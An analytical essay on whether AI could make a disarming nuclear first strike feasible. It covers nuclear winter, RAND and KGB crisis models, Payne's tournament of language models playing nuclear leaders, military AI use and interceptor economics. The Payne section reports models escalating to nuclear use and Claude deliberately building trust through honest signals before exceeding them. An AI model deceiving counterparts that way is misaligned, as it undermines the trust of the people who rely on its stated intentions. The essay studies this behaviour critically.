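In her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire*, the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden describes how American planners for decades counted only blast when they calculated the damage from nuclear weapons, although fire had burned out much of Hiroshima. The planners said that fire damage depended too much on the weather and the contents of buildings to predict. Eden thinks the habits of their organisations explain more of the omission. The air force had spent much of the Second World War learning to destroy particular buildings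 with high explosives, and afterwards it built its expertise, tests and damage tables around blast. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a method for predicting fire damage, but the government dropped the effort in the early 1990s.

Eden concludes that fires from modern weapons would often, and predictably, destroy a much larger area than blast. If fire reached twice as far as the blast damage, it would cover four times the area. This makes little difference to a missile in an underground silo, but it matters greatly to an attacker hoping to limit damage to itself. In the earlier example, an average of 2.4 warheads got through A's defences. A blast-only model would count those warheads correctly but badly underestimate the damage to A's cities. More computing power would not have corrected this error, but an AI system that read widely might have, because the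 evidence from Hiroshima was available.

The planners also left out the effects of smoke. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. A year later, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that temperatures in the middle of continents could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, which they called nuclear winter. Other scientists soon used more detailed models and found milder cooling, which some of them called a nuclear autumn.

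Scientists still disagree about how much would burn in a nuclear war, how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. Alan Robock and his colleagues estimated in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia would cool the world by 7 to 8 °C. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia estimated that the famine after such a war could kill more than five billion people.

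The sharpest dispute concerns a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Robock's group expects about five million tonnes of soot to reach the upper atmosphere and cool the world by more than 1 °C. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires in 2018 and found that most of the soot would stay too low to have much effect. Robock's group replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in 2020 that the cooling depends heavily on the amount of fuel. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found large uncertainties at many of the steps between the explosions and their effects on people.

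A strike on silos in open country would probably produce much less soot than an attack on cities. But airfields, ports and headquarters are often near cities, so even a pure counterforce attack might burn some cities.

This dispute affects whether A should strike first in the game between A and B. In the first version, A valued peace at 0, a successful strike at 1 and a failed one at −100. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that smoke from a successful attack would ruin A's harvests, which A considers as bad as retaliation. The value of success falls to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. If waiting is safe, A should then wait even if the strike is certain to disarm B. Striking would be better than waiting only if A were more than 99 per cent sure that the smoke would do it no serious harm, and the science doesn't justify that much confidence for an attack that burned cities. Sagan made a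 similar point in the 1980s, when he warned that a large first strike might be suicidal even if the victim never fired back.

### Why a chess engine's win is predictable

A good reply to much of this is that a sufficiently capable planner would win a war even if nobody can predict its course. Someone watching a strong chess engine play an amateur can't predict its moves, but can be almost certain that it will win. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the same argument about the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

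Heninger's pinball essay met a similar objection. A commenter on LessWrong's copy, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argued that an unpredictable ball doesn't prove that a player's skill has a ceiling. Heninger himself explains that professionals do so well by catching the ball on a flipper, then aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it spends little time where its path is chaotic. Another commenter, on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected a capable AI to choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

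*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* says that the argument from chaos seems to prove too much, since it would also show that humans can't plan. The essay adds that people may be able to control what they can't predict. For example, a double pendulum (one rod hanging from another) can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. AI Impacts agrees that engineers can sometimes control chaos or design around it. But to control the weather, they would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew.

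These replies are right about most planning because planners get feedback. Suppose an error doubles at every step. After ten steps it is 1,024 times its original size. If the planner can check after each step and cut the error back to its original size, the error never more than doubles. A chess engine receives the exact position after every move, so a surprise does little harm. A pinball player who traps the ball similarly stops earlier errors from growing.

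The chess comparison is therefore strongest before a strike, while A can still watch and reconsider. A large lead in AI could be a real advantage in this phase. After the launch, A would have very little feedback.

In the earlier example, an attack that destroyed each of B's 300 launchers with probability 0.99 had only about a 5 per cent chance of leaving none. If A could see which launchers had survived and attack them again before any of them fired, with the same chance of success, the chance of leaving none would rise to about 97 per cent. The second attack would use about three more warheads on average. A second look could also reveal a mistake that affected the whole attack, such as a wrong estimate of the strength of B's silos.

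Meanwhile, however, B's surviving crews would be preparing to fire. Suppose they have standing orders and need ten minutes, while A needs five minutes to assess the damage and ten more to deliver the second attack. The second attack would land five minutes too late. If AI made the assessment instant, the attack would land just as B's missiles were leaving. To do better, A would need weapons already waiting nearby, and even those would not help against a submarine that A had lost track of, which might not reveal its position until it fired.

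Chess also has an easier standard of success than a disarming strike. An engine can lose several pawns, or even its queen, and still win the game. A disarming strike is more like having to win without losing a single piece. An engine is very likely to beat an amateur, but much less likely to meet that standard.

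## What computer models of nuclear crises have shown

Researchers and governments have modeled nuclear crises on computers for decades. In the 1980s, RAND did so to replay imaginary wars, and the KGB did so to get early warning of an American attack. In 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, did so to see how language models behave when they play national leaders. Each project had to model something a first-strike planner would also need, such as an opponent's decisions or the balance of power, though none was meant to find a disarming first strike.

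### Rule-based superpowers at RAND

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, was worried about the state of American strategy analysis. Analysts relied on war games and mathematical models. In a war game, teams of people played each side and brought in politics and misjudgement, but nobody could replay it with one thing changed and be sure what had caused a different result. A mathematical model always gave the same answer for the same inputs, but left out most of the politics. In 1980 RAND started work on what became the RAND Strategy Assessment System, which was meant to combine the two methods. Computer programs replaced the human teams, as Davis and Winnefeld explain in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (1983).

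The Red Agent played the Soviet Union and the Blue Agent played the United States. A third program played all the other countries, and a fourth worked out the results of the fighting. Red and Blue each had layers like a real chain of command, with a national leadership at the top and theatre commanders below it. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes the military layers as consisting largely of rules that a person could read and a computer could run. An invented example is "If Blue has used a nuclear weapon and is attacking Red's radars, prepare to launch on warning."

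Most defence models of the time concentrated on what the weapons could do. Davis and Howe (1990) wanted to include strategy and command as well, so in *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)* they gave each theatre commander an "analytic war plan". An attacker's plan covered, for example, how many main sectors to attack in and which ones.

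An analyst who wanted to know why Red had escalated could read the rule responsible, change it and run the war again. The system also made it practical to test many assumptions together. Ten yes-or-no assumptions give 1,024 combinations, and a computer can simulate a war for each. If 300 of those wars end in a nuclear exchange, the analyst can look for the assumptions they have in common. That result would not mean a 29 per cent chance of nuclear war, because there is no reason to think that the 1,024 combinations are equally likely.

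The system's main weakness was that the Red Agent contained American ideas about Soviet behaviour. Its developers could compare their rules with Soviet writings and past crises, but not with a nuclear war. A later version had two alternative models of each side's national leadership, so analysts could see whether a result depended on one view of Soviet leaders. But if a planner asked whether Red would retaliate after losing most of its missiles, the answer would still reflect the developers' beliefs.

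People could also play alongside the programs. Bennett and Davis (1984) write in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that experience with the prototype raised very challenging questions about how to use humans and machines together.

### VRYAN and the war scare of 1983

The KGB's program was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of the public information about it comes from a secret 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). According to the board, the program was meant to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and to warn when Soviet strength had declined so far relative to American strength that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified.

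The Soviet program used more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to passages quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. These elements reportedly covered the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The program set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power as a percentage of that. Soviet officials reportedly considered 70 comfortable, 60 fairly safe and 40 dangerously low. By 1984 the score was reportedly 45.

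A score of this kind depends heavily on its weights. Suppose state B has half of A's industrial output, as many warheads as A, and 40 per cent of A's advanced technology. With equal weights, B scores 63. If industry counts for 60 per cent of the total and the other two for 20 per cent each, B scores 58. If warheads count for 60 per cent instead, B scores 78. An analyst's opinion about what matters could therefore determine whether B is judged to be in danger.

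The score can also fall when B's deterrent has not weakened. If A's technology improved until B had only 20 per cent as much, B's score with equal weights would drop from 63 to 57, even if A could not find any more submarines. Adding more factors wouldn't fix this, because a country can be far weaker overall and still have a secure second strike.

Alongside the program, the KGB ran a worldwide intelligence operation called RYAN, in which officers abroad looked for signs of a coming attack, such as lights burning late in government buildings. According to a CIA history of the period (1997), memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the operation, and the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting the information. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers sent alarming reports they didn't believe because Moscow had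 asked for them. An operation that collects mainly alarming signs will find some even if no one is planning an attack.

In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took other steps that American analysts had previously seen only in real crises. The PFIAB report considered whether this was propaganda, a power struggle in Moscow or real fear. In a later summary published by the National Security Archive, one of its authors said that Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the United States was planning a first strike. A CIA analysis from December 1983 had judged instead that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon.

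Both may be partly right, since a government can exaggerate a fear that it really has. VRYAN's contribution is harder to judge. The board thought the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the scare, but they also had other reasons to be afraid, including the new American missiles about to arrive in West Germany. The program probably strengthened Soviet leaders' existing fear and made it look like a measured result. Schelling described this danger, in which one side's fear of a surprise attack gives it a reason to attack first.

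### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states resemble the superpowers of around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads, better technology and a cautious leader. State Beta has 347 warheads, a larger army and a leader whom the instructions describe as unpredictable. The crises include a dispute over resources, a threat to an alliance, a struggle to save a regime and mutual fear of a first strike. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline.

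In each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne gave each option a number, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The scale runs from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, an all-out exchange. Battlefield nuclear use starts at 450, and the threat of a strategic strike is 850. Nuclear actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which moved the action up the ladder by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

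At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the level of strategic threats. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached or passed each level.

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Strategic threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
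| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes list these two as deliberate choices, but the main text and Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), attribute them to accidents.

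No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, and opponents de-escalated after a quarter of them.

A deadline seemed to make a great difference. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline, and its highest action in a typical game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900.

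These numbers are small. If deadlines had no effect, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. That is unlikely but not extraordinary, particularly for one of the most striking of many comparisons. Payne also points out that the games with deadlines used different crises, which may explain some of the change.

### Deception and bad predictions

The models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time. Claude's matched in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level moves and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Payne interprets this as Claude deliberately building trust and then exploiting it, and some of Claude's written reasoning supports him. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

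According to the paper's appendix, an opponent saw each signal only after making its own choice for that turn. A false signal could therefore mislead the opponent only about later moves, not the one it accompanied. Real leaders can mislead each other more directly, because a threat or a promise may arrive days before the action.

Payne considers the models fairly good at predicting each other in open-ended games. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But a major conventional operation and nuclear posturing are only 95 points apart, so a forecast that misses by about that much could mistake one for the other.

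The models made their worst prediction errors near deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won outright. On the last turn of another game, Gemini expected an all-out conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had 18 turns to learn from, but in nearly all of them GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

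This problem would be harder for a planner trying to predict B's response to a first strike, because no nuclear-armed government has ever had to decide how to respond to one.

### A scoring system that favours escalation

Payne's rules strongly rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. If A chooses a conventional operation at 80 while B uses battlefield nuclear weapons at 450, the gap is 370. If A makes a small concession at −5 instead, the gap grows to 455 and A loses more territory. It is much less surprising that no model ever made a concession, given that a concession could only lose territory.

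The rules also made last-minute gambles attractive. If victory is worth 1 and nuclear retaliation −100, as before, and losing the crisis is worth −10, a leader who is certain to lose by waiting should attack only if the chance of victory rather than retaliation is above 89 per cent. If retaliation is also worth −10, any chance of victory is enough. Payne's game does reduce both sides' forces after nuclear fighting, and it ends in mutual destruction if both choose all-out war on the same turn. But his record of wins and losses counts a country that lost a disputed province and one that suffered a nuclear attack as equally beaten.

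The instructions encouraged the same behavior. In one crisis, the aggressor's instructions included the statement that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude gave that as a reason to press its advantage at once.

Payne partly answers this in his paper. He considers a related objection that the Cold War setting steered the models, and replies that the same setting produced very different behaviour. GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game against itself without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, and Claude never chose all-out war. The models also didn't see the numbers on the ladder, and Payne says he reminded them how devastating a nuclear war would be. He describes territory as a stand-in for any kind of strategic advantage, including influence and credibility.

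This is a good defence of the differences between models, since all three played under the same rules, but it does much less to explain why nuclear use was so common overall. Rerunning the games with scoring that makes both sides lose heavily from any nuclear exchange would help settle the matter. If 95 per cent of games still included nuclear use, the models would probably be the cause, whereas a fall to 20 per cent would mean that most of the original result came from the rules.

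### Other tests of language models

In an earlier study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had five language models run eight imaginary countries. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and an untuned version of GPT-4, which lacked the training that makes chatbots helpful and polite. All five escalated to some degree, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The untuned model was the most violent. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author, describes the experiments in Hirsh (2025), *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history.

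In the same year, Max Lamparth, Schneider and others compared models with people in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. National security experts played the game, and language models then played their parts. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly influenced them. The study also found considerable agreement between the experts and the models on the broad choices. Payne's tournament had no human comparison of this kind, so nobody can say how often people would have used nuclear weapons under his rules.

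In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested models from the same three companies on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating the other but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it did much worse as a result, and Anthropic's adapted to its opponent. This resembles the pattern in the open-ended nuclear games, so the differences between the companies' models probably don't depend on the rules of one game. The results are not evidence for the high rate of nuclear use in those games, because the prisoner's dilemma doesn't include nuclear weapons.

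### No launchers to find

These experiments measure how language models behave in a game with written rules, and they leave out almost all of the problem that a first-strike planner has to solve. Payne's state profiles describe the survivability of Alpha's forces as "high" and of Beta's as "moderate". The models don't search for submarines, tell launchers from decoys or estimate whether a silo door will hold. When one side attacks, the program uses a formula to calculate each side's losses, so a sure way to win would only reveal something about that formula. The results also don't show that a disarming strike is impossible, since a program built for the game would probably play it much better than these models did.

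The experiments are more informative about the advice models might give. A government might test a model on open-ended crises, find it restrained, and then consult it in a real crisis with a deadline. If GPT-5.2's behaviour is typical, those tests would be a poor guide to its recommendations. Payne accepts that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to support the people who make those decisions.

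### What armed forces use AI for

The military uses of AI publicly known in 2026 are more ordinary than planning a nuclear war. The best-known American system is Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson explained in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that it began with computer vision, software that identifies objects in camera footage. The present version, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources. American forces used it in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the system identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons to attack them.

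Planning a counterforce strike also involves matching weapons to targets, and AI can evidently help people do that faster. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The Pentagon has also bought general-purpose language models. In July 2025 it announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Klare reports in *AI Goes to War* (2026). It later opened GenAI.mil, a platform where staff can research questions, format documents and analyse video or images. A strategy announced in January 2026 aims to give about three million military and civilian personnel access to AI tools.

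Less is public about AI in nuclear forces. In November 2024, as Shanahan notes, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement does not rule out using AI for warning, intelligence and planning. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to bring AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

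The New Republic, citing contracts and commanders' statements, has argued that the kind of AI used against Iran is now coming to nuclear operations. It is particularly concerned about "left of launch" operations, which try to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. Contracts are good evidence of what the armed forces want, but they don't show that the technology works against a nuclear power's hidden forces. No public evidence shows that any state has an AI system that searches for a disarming first strike, though a state that had one would have good reason to keep it secret.

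### The false report about a Chinese ship

A recent incident involved a much simpler use of AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

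According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation.

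One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The second claim is a matter of opinion, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. CNN relied on anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Several other outlets ran the story, including Ynet in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* and The New Republic in *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, but they repeated CNN's account without confirming it independently.

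If the account is right, the chatbot made an ordinary mistake that a second analyst could have caught by checking the cargo list. The standard format made the mistake harder to notice because it did not show officers that the conclusion had come from a chatbot. Officials familiar with the systems told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

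## From a calculated advantage to a decision to strike

Suppose A's AI system finds a plan for disarming B and estimates a 100 per cent chance of success. A's president has to decide how far to trust that estimate, and B's leaders, if they hear about the system, have to decide how much to fear it. They may react very differently to the same evidence, because A gains from attacking only if it is nearly certain of success, while B has reason to change its forces as soon as it seriously doubts that they would survive.

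### Confidence without a rehearsal

A can test its missiles, follow one of B's submarines for a month and drill its own crews, but it can't practise destroying all of B's submarines at once. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this problem affects every part of a disarming strike, including a cyberattack on NC3. A's confidence in the whole plan therefore has to come from a model. Lalwani added that to be certain where all of B's weapons were, a system would also have to be certain that it had seen through every countermeasure.

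A careful president would allow for the model being wrong. Let q be the probability that it is right, and r the strike's chance of success if it is wrong. If the model promises certain success, the overall chance is

q + (1 − q)r.

If r is 0.5, the president must be 98 per cent sure of the model to reach the 99 per cent threshold from the earlier game. A record of about 150 similar predictions without a mistake would support that much trust with 95 per cent confidence. A might have 150 correct predictions of where B's launchers would be the next morning, but those would test only one part of the plan, against crews who weren't expecting an attack.

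A president who feared that B would strike first would need less confidence in the model. When there was a 10 per cent chance of such a strike, the threshold fell to about 87 per cent, and the president would have to be only about 74 per cent sure of the model. A president who ignored the system in a quiet year might therefore act on it in a crisis, without learning anything new about whether it worked.

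People also tend to misjudge new machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three stages that many technologies go through. At first, users expect too much and stop looking for errors, which psychologists call automation bias. Later, often after accidents, they trust the technology too little. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Some followed the aid's advice even when it contradicted instruments that were always right. Union generals in the American Civil War trusted new technology too little when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones.

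A could reach the third stage with image recognition, because analysts can check its results every day, but not with disarming strikes, because the first real test would be the war.

Even a government that trusted the calculation might not attack. Winter-Levy points out that the United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them against the Soviet Union. He says that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. This is evidence against assuming that a state will use every advantage it has. But for most of those years the United States had at most a few dozen bombs, so a quick victory was far from certain. It also had less to fear from a failed attack than A would, since the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

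A later case is closer to A's position. According to Pimpale's longer essay, a secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. The United States did not attack, though it had many reasons for restraint besides doubts about the calculation.

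Pimpale thinks better accuracy could weaken that restraint. A warhead that lands within a few metres of a silo can be much smaller, and he estimates that an attack with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A president might find such an attack easier to order, but it would still risk millions of deaths in A's own cities if it failed.

### Can the attacker outspend the defender?

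Pimpale makes the strongest case that A could have good reason to be confident. He argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike have remained because overcoming them all was too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable, even without devising a brilliant plan. If A had far more satellites, drones and interceptors than it expected to need, small errors in its calculations would matter less.

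His argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each extra dollar the other side spends on weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's stayed the same, the advantage would shift to the side with the interceptors. Suppose B spends $100 million on 100 more missiles, and A needs one interceptor for each. A would have to spend $1 billion at the old interceptor price, but only $10 million at the new one.

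| Price of an interceptor | What A must spend | A's spending for each dollar of B's |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | $10 |
| $1 million | $100 million | $1 |
| $100,000 | $10 million | 10 cents |

In the first row, B can defeat the defence by building more missiles, but in the last row B would go bankrupt before it could build enough. A would need a hundredfold cut in price to get from the first row to the last. Pimpale predicts that AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, which would only bring A to the middle row.

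His figures on labour costs suggest a smaller saving still. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. The rest, 31 to 51 per cent, goes on building and launching rockets. If AI reduces a share f of the costs by a factor of s, the total falls by a factor of

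1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Even if AI made all research and office work free, total costs would fall by a factor of about two at the company that spends more on production and about three at the other. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by 68 to 80 per cent, and a hundredfold saving would require them to fall by at least 97 per cent.

Pimpale replies that making the parts a company buys also takes a lot of office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, and the maker has to recover that expense from a small number of sales. Military products have extra costs for paperwork and security clearances. This is a good reason to expect larger savings than the companies' accounts suggest. But the suppliers also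 need materials, factories and physical tests, and Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics, so people would still have to assemble the hardware.

Mass production matters at least as much as AI here. If an interceptor cost $10 billion to develop, that would add about $227 million to the price of each of 44 interceptors, the number Pimpale says the United States has now. Spread over 100,000 interceptors, it would add only $100,000 to each, but that is the whole target price, so nothing would be left for building them. If AI cut the development cost to $1 billion, it would add $10,000 to each, leaving $90,000 for everything else.

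Pimpale's longer essay proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At the launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram mentioned earlier, putting a 100 kg interceptor into orbit would cost about $150,000, more than the interceptor is supposed to cost altogether. Building 100,000 in three years would also mean finishing more than 90 a day. Car factories are faster, so the rate isn't absurd, but A would need new factories and a huge number of launches.

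The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale puts the success rate of current American interceptors at 55 per cent. If each attempt is independent, three interceptors give A a 91 per cent chance of stopping a single warhead. Three would cost $300,000 at $100,000 each, still well below the price of the missile. But if the missile releases four warheads and 16 decoys that A can't tell apart, A needs 60 interceptors, which cost $6 million. B would then have the cost advantage again, unless the decoys were very expensive.

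Interceptors in orbit might avoid this by hitting the missile before it releases its warheads. But interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are out of reach when any given missile takes off. If one in 50 is close enough, A needs 150 in orbit for each missile that B could fire at the same moment, so that three are available to hit it. At $100,000 per interceptor, that would cost $15 million per missile.

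A first strike would reduce these numbers, because A would have to intercept only the missiles that survived. If the strike destroyed 90 per cent of B's missiles, A would need six ground-based interceptors for each missile B had added, instead of 60. They would cost $600,000, plus the cost of attacking the launcher. If the strike destroyed only half, A would need 30, at $3 million. Whether A has enough interceptors therefore depends on how well its strike works, which A can't test.

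The assumption that B's costs stay the same is also too simple. Pimpale himself expects Russia to use freely available AI models a few years behind the best ones, and these could make missiles and decoys cheaper too. Many of B's countermeasures, such as netting over roads, need hardly any research. The cost argument works better for surveillance than for interceptors, because A doesn't have to double its satellites when B doubles its launchers. A state with a large lead in AI might be able to afford to watch all of B's territory, but not to defend against everything it missed.

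### Windows of vulnerability

Even a defender that could restore its deterrent might not do so in time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress gives one state an advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If the first is faster, a window of vulnerability opens. Its length is

(time until B notices + time B needs to respond) − time until A is ready.

If the result is zero or less, there is no window. The table uses invented times, in months after A's breakthrough in AI.

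| A's advantage | A is ready | B notices | B needs | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satellites, which B answers with shelters and decoys | 24 | 6 | 12 | None |
| New satellites, which B answers with new submarines | 24 | 6 | 72 | 54 months |
| Better software for existing sensors | 3 | 18 | 12 | 27 months |

B can watch A launch thousands of satellites or build a missile defence, and can start to respond before A finishes. But B may not know that A has found a better way to analyse the recordings and images it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks a hidden gain like this could give A a larger window of advantage than visible construction would, even though the construction might add more to A's capability.

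A hidden advantage has limits, because better software still depends on what A's existing sensors record. A would also have had very little time to check the software when the window opened. After three months, the president would have only a short record of its performance, and waiting for a longer one would give B more time to find out about the advantage.

Secrecy also prevents A from using the advantage to bargain. In his longer essay, Pimpale compares a hidden build-up with a public one. A public build-up might make B give in without a war, but B would see what it needed to counter. A hidden one gives B less chance to respond, but A can benefit from it only by attacking, and a single spy could expose it. Pimpale expects A to win a public contest of measures and countermeasures because its better AI would let it improve its designs faster. He estimates that going from a sufficient lead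 in AI to a workable strike would take two to five years.

He also accepts that AI would stop speeding up research once people couldn't run experiments fast enough. The cost formula applies to time as well. If AI can do 80 per cent of the work on a new interceptor ten times faster but can't speed up the remaining tests and construction, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster, so a ten-year project would take nearly three years. Winter-Levy expects further delays while governments test the system, rewrite their plans and win political approval.

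A also has to stay ahead for long enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether this is likely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every intellectual task.) A system might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival with today's AI but not over one only slightly behind. Rivals could also steal the leader's model, since AI companies probably can't keep out the most capable state hackers. A stolen model wouldn't give B any satellites or submarines, but it could help B look for its own weaknesses and design countermeasures.

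### What the threatened state believes

B usually can't check whether A has a hidden advantage, so it has to act on what it suspects. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, concluded that a system for tracking and targeting nuclear launchers could undermine stability if rivals merely believed it worked. They added that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did. B might give way if A could certainly disarm it. But if A could destroy most but not all of B's weapons, A might be tempted to try in a crisis, and B might fire early to avoid losing them.

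The study drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target its rival's forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that generate fakes, disagreed because it expected defenders to fool such systems. The study's conclusion about belief is therefore an expert judgement rather than an experimental result, but it doesn't depend on which group was right about the technology.

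Geist and Lohn point to a change in Russia's missile plans. Around 2000, Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later decided to build the Sarmat, a new silo-based missile with several warheads, apparently because it feared that the United States would learn to find the mobile ones. Silos are easier to destroy than mobile missiles, so Russia would be under pressure to launch the Sarmat before an attack landed. MacDonald's later modelling suggests that mobile missiles were safer than Moscow feared. If so, Russia responded to an exaggerated threat by making its forces more dangerous to everyone, including itself.

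Russia's fear had some basis. In the late 1980s, the United States ran a project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which was meant to use rule-based AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bomber crews to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The AI of the time was not good enough, but the project showed that American planners wanted to be able to target these missiles.

Goldstein and Salib, like Winter-Levy, think the winner of an AGI race would have only limited power over nuclear rivals if deterrence survived. But if AGI threatens deterrence, they expect the race to be extremely dangerous whoever wins, because nuclear states will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate.

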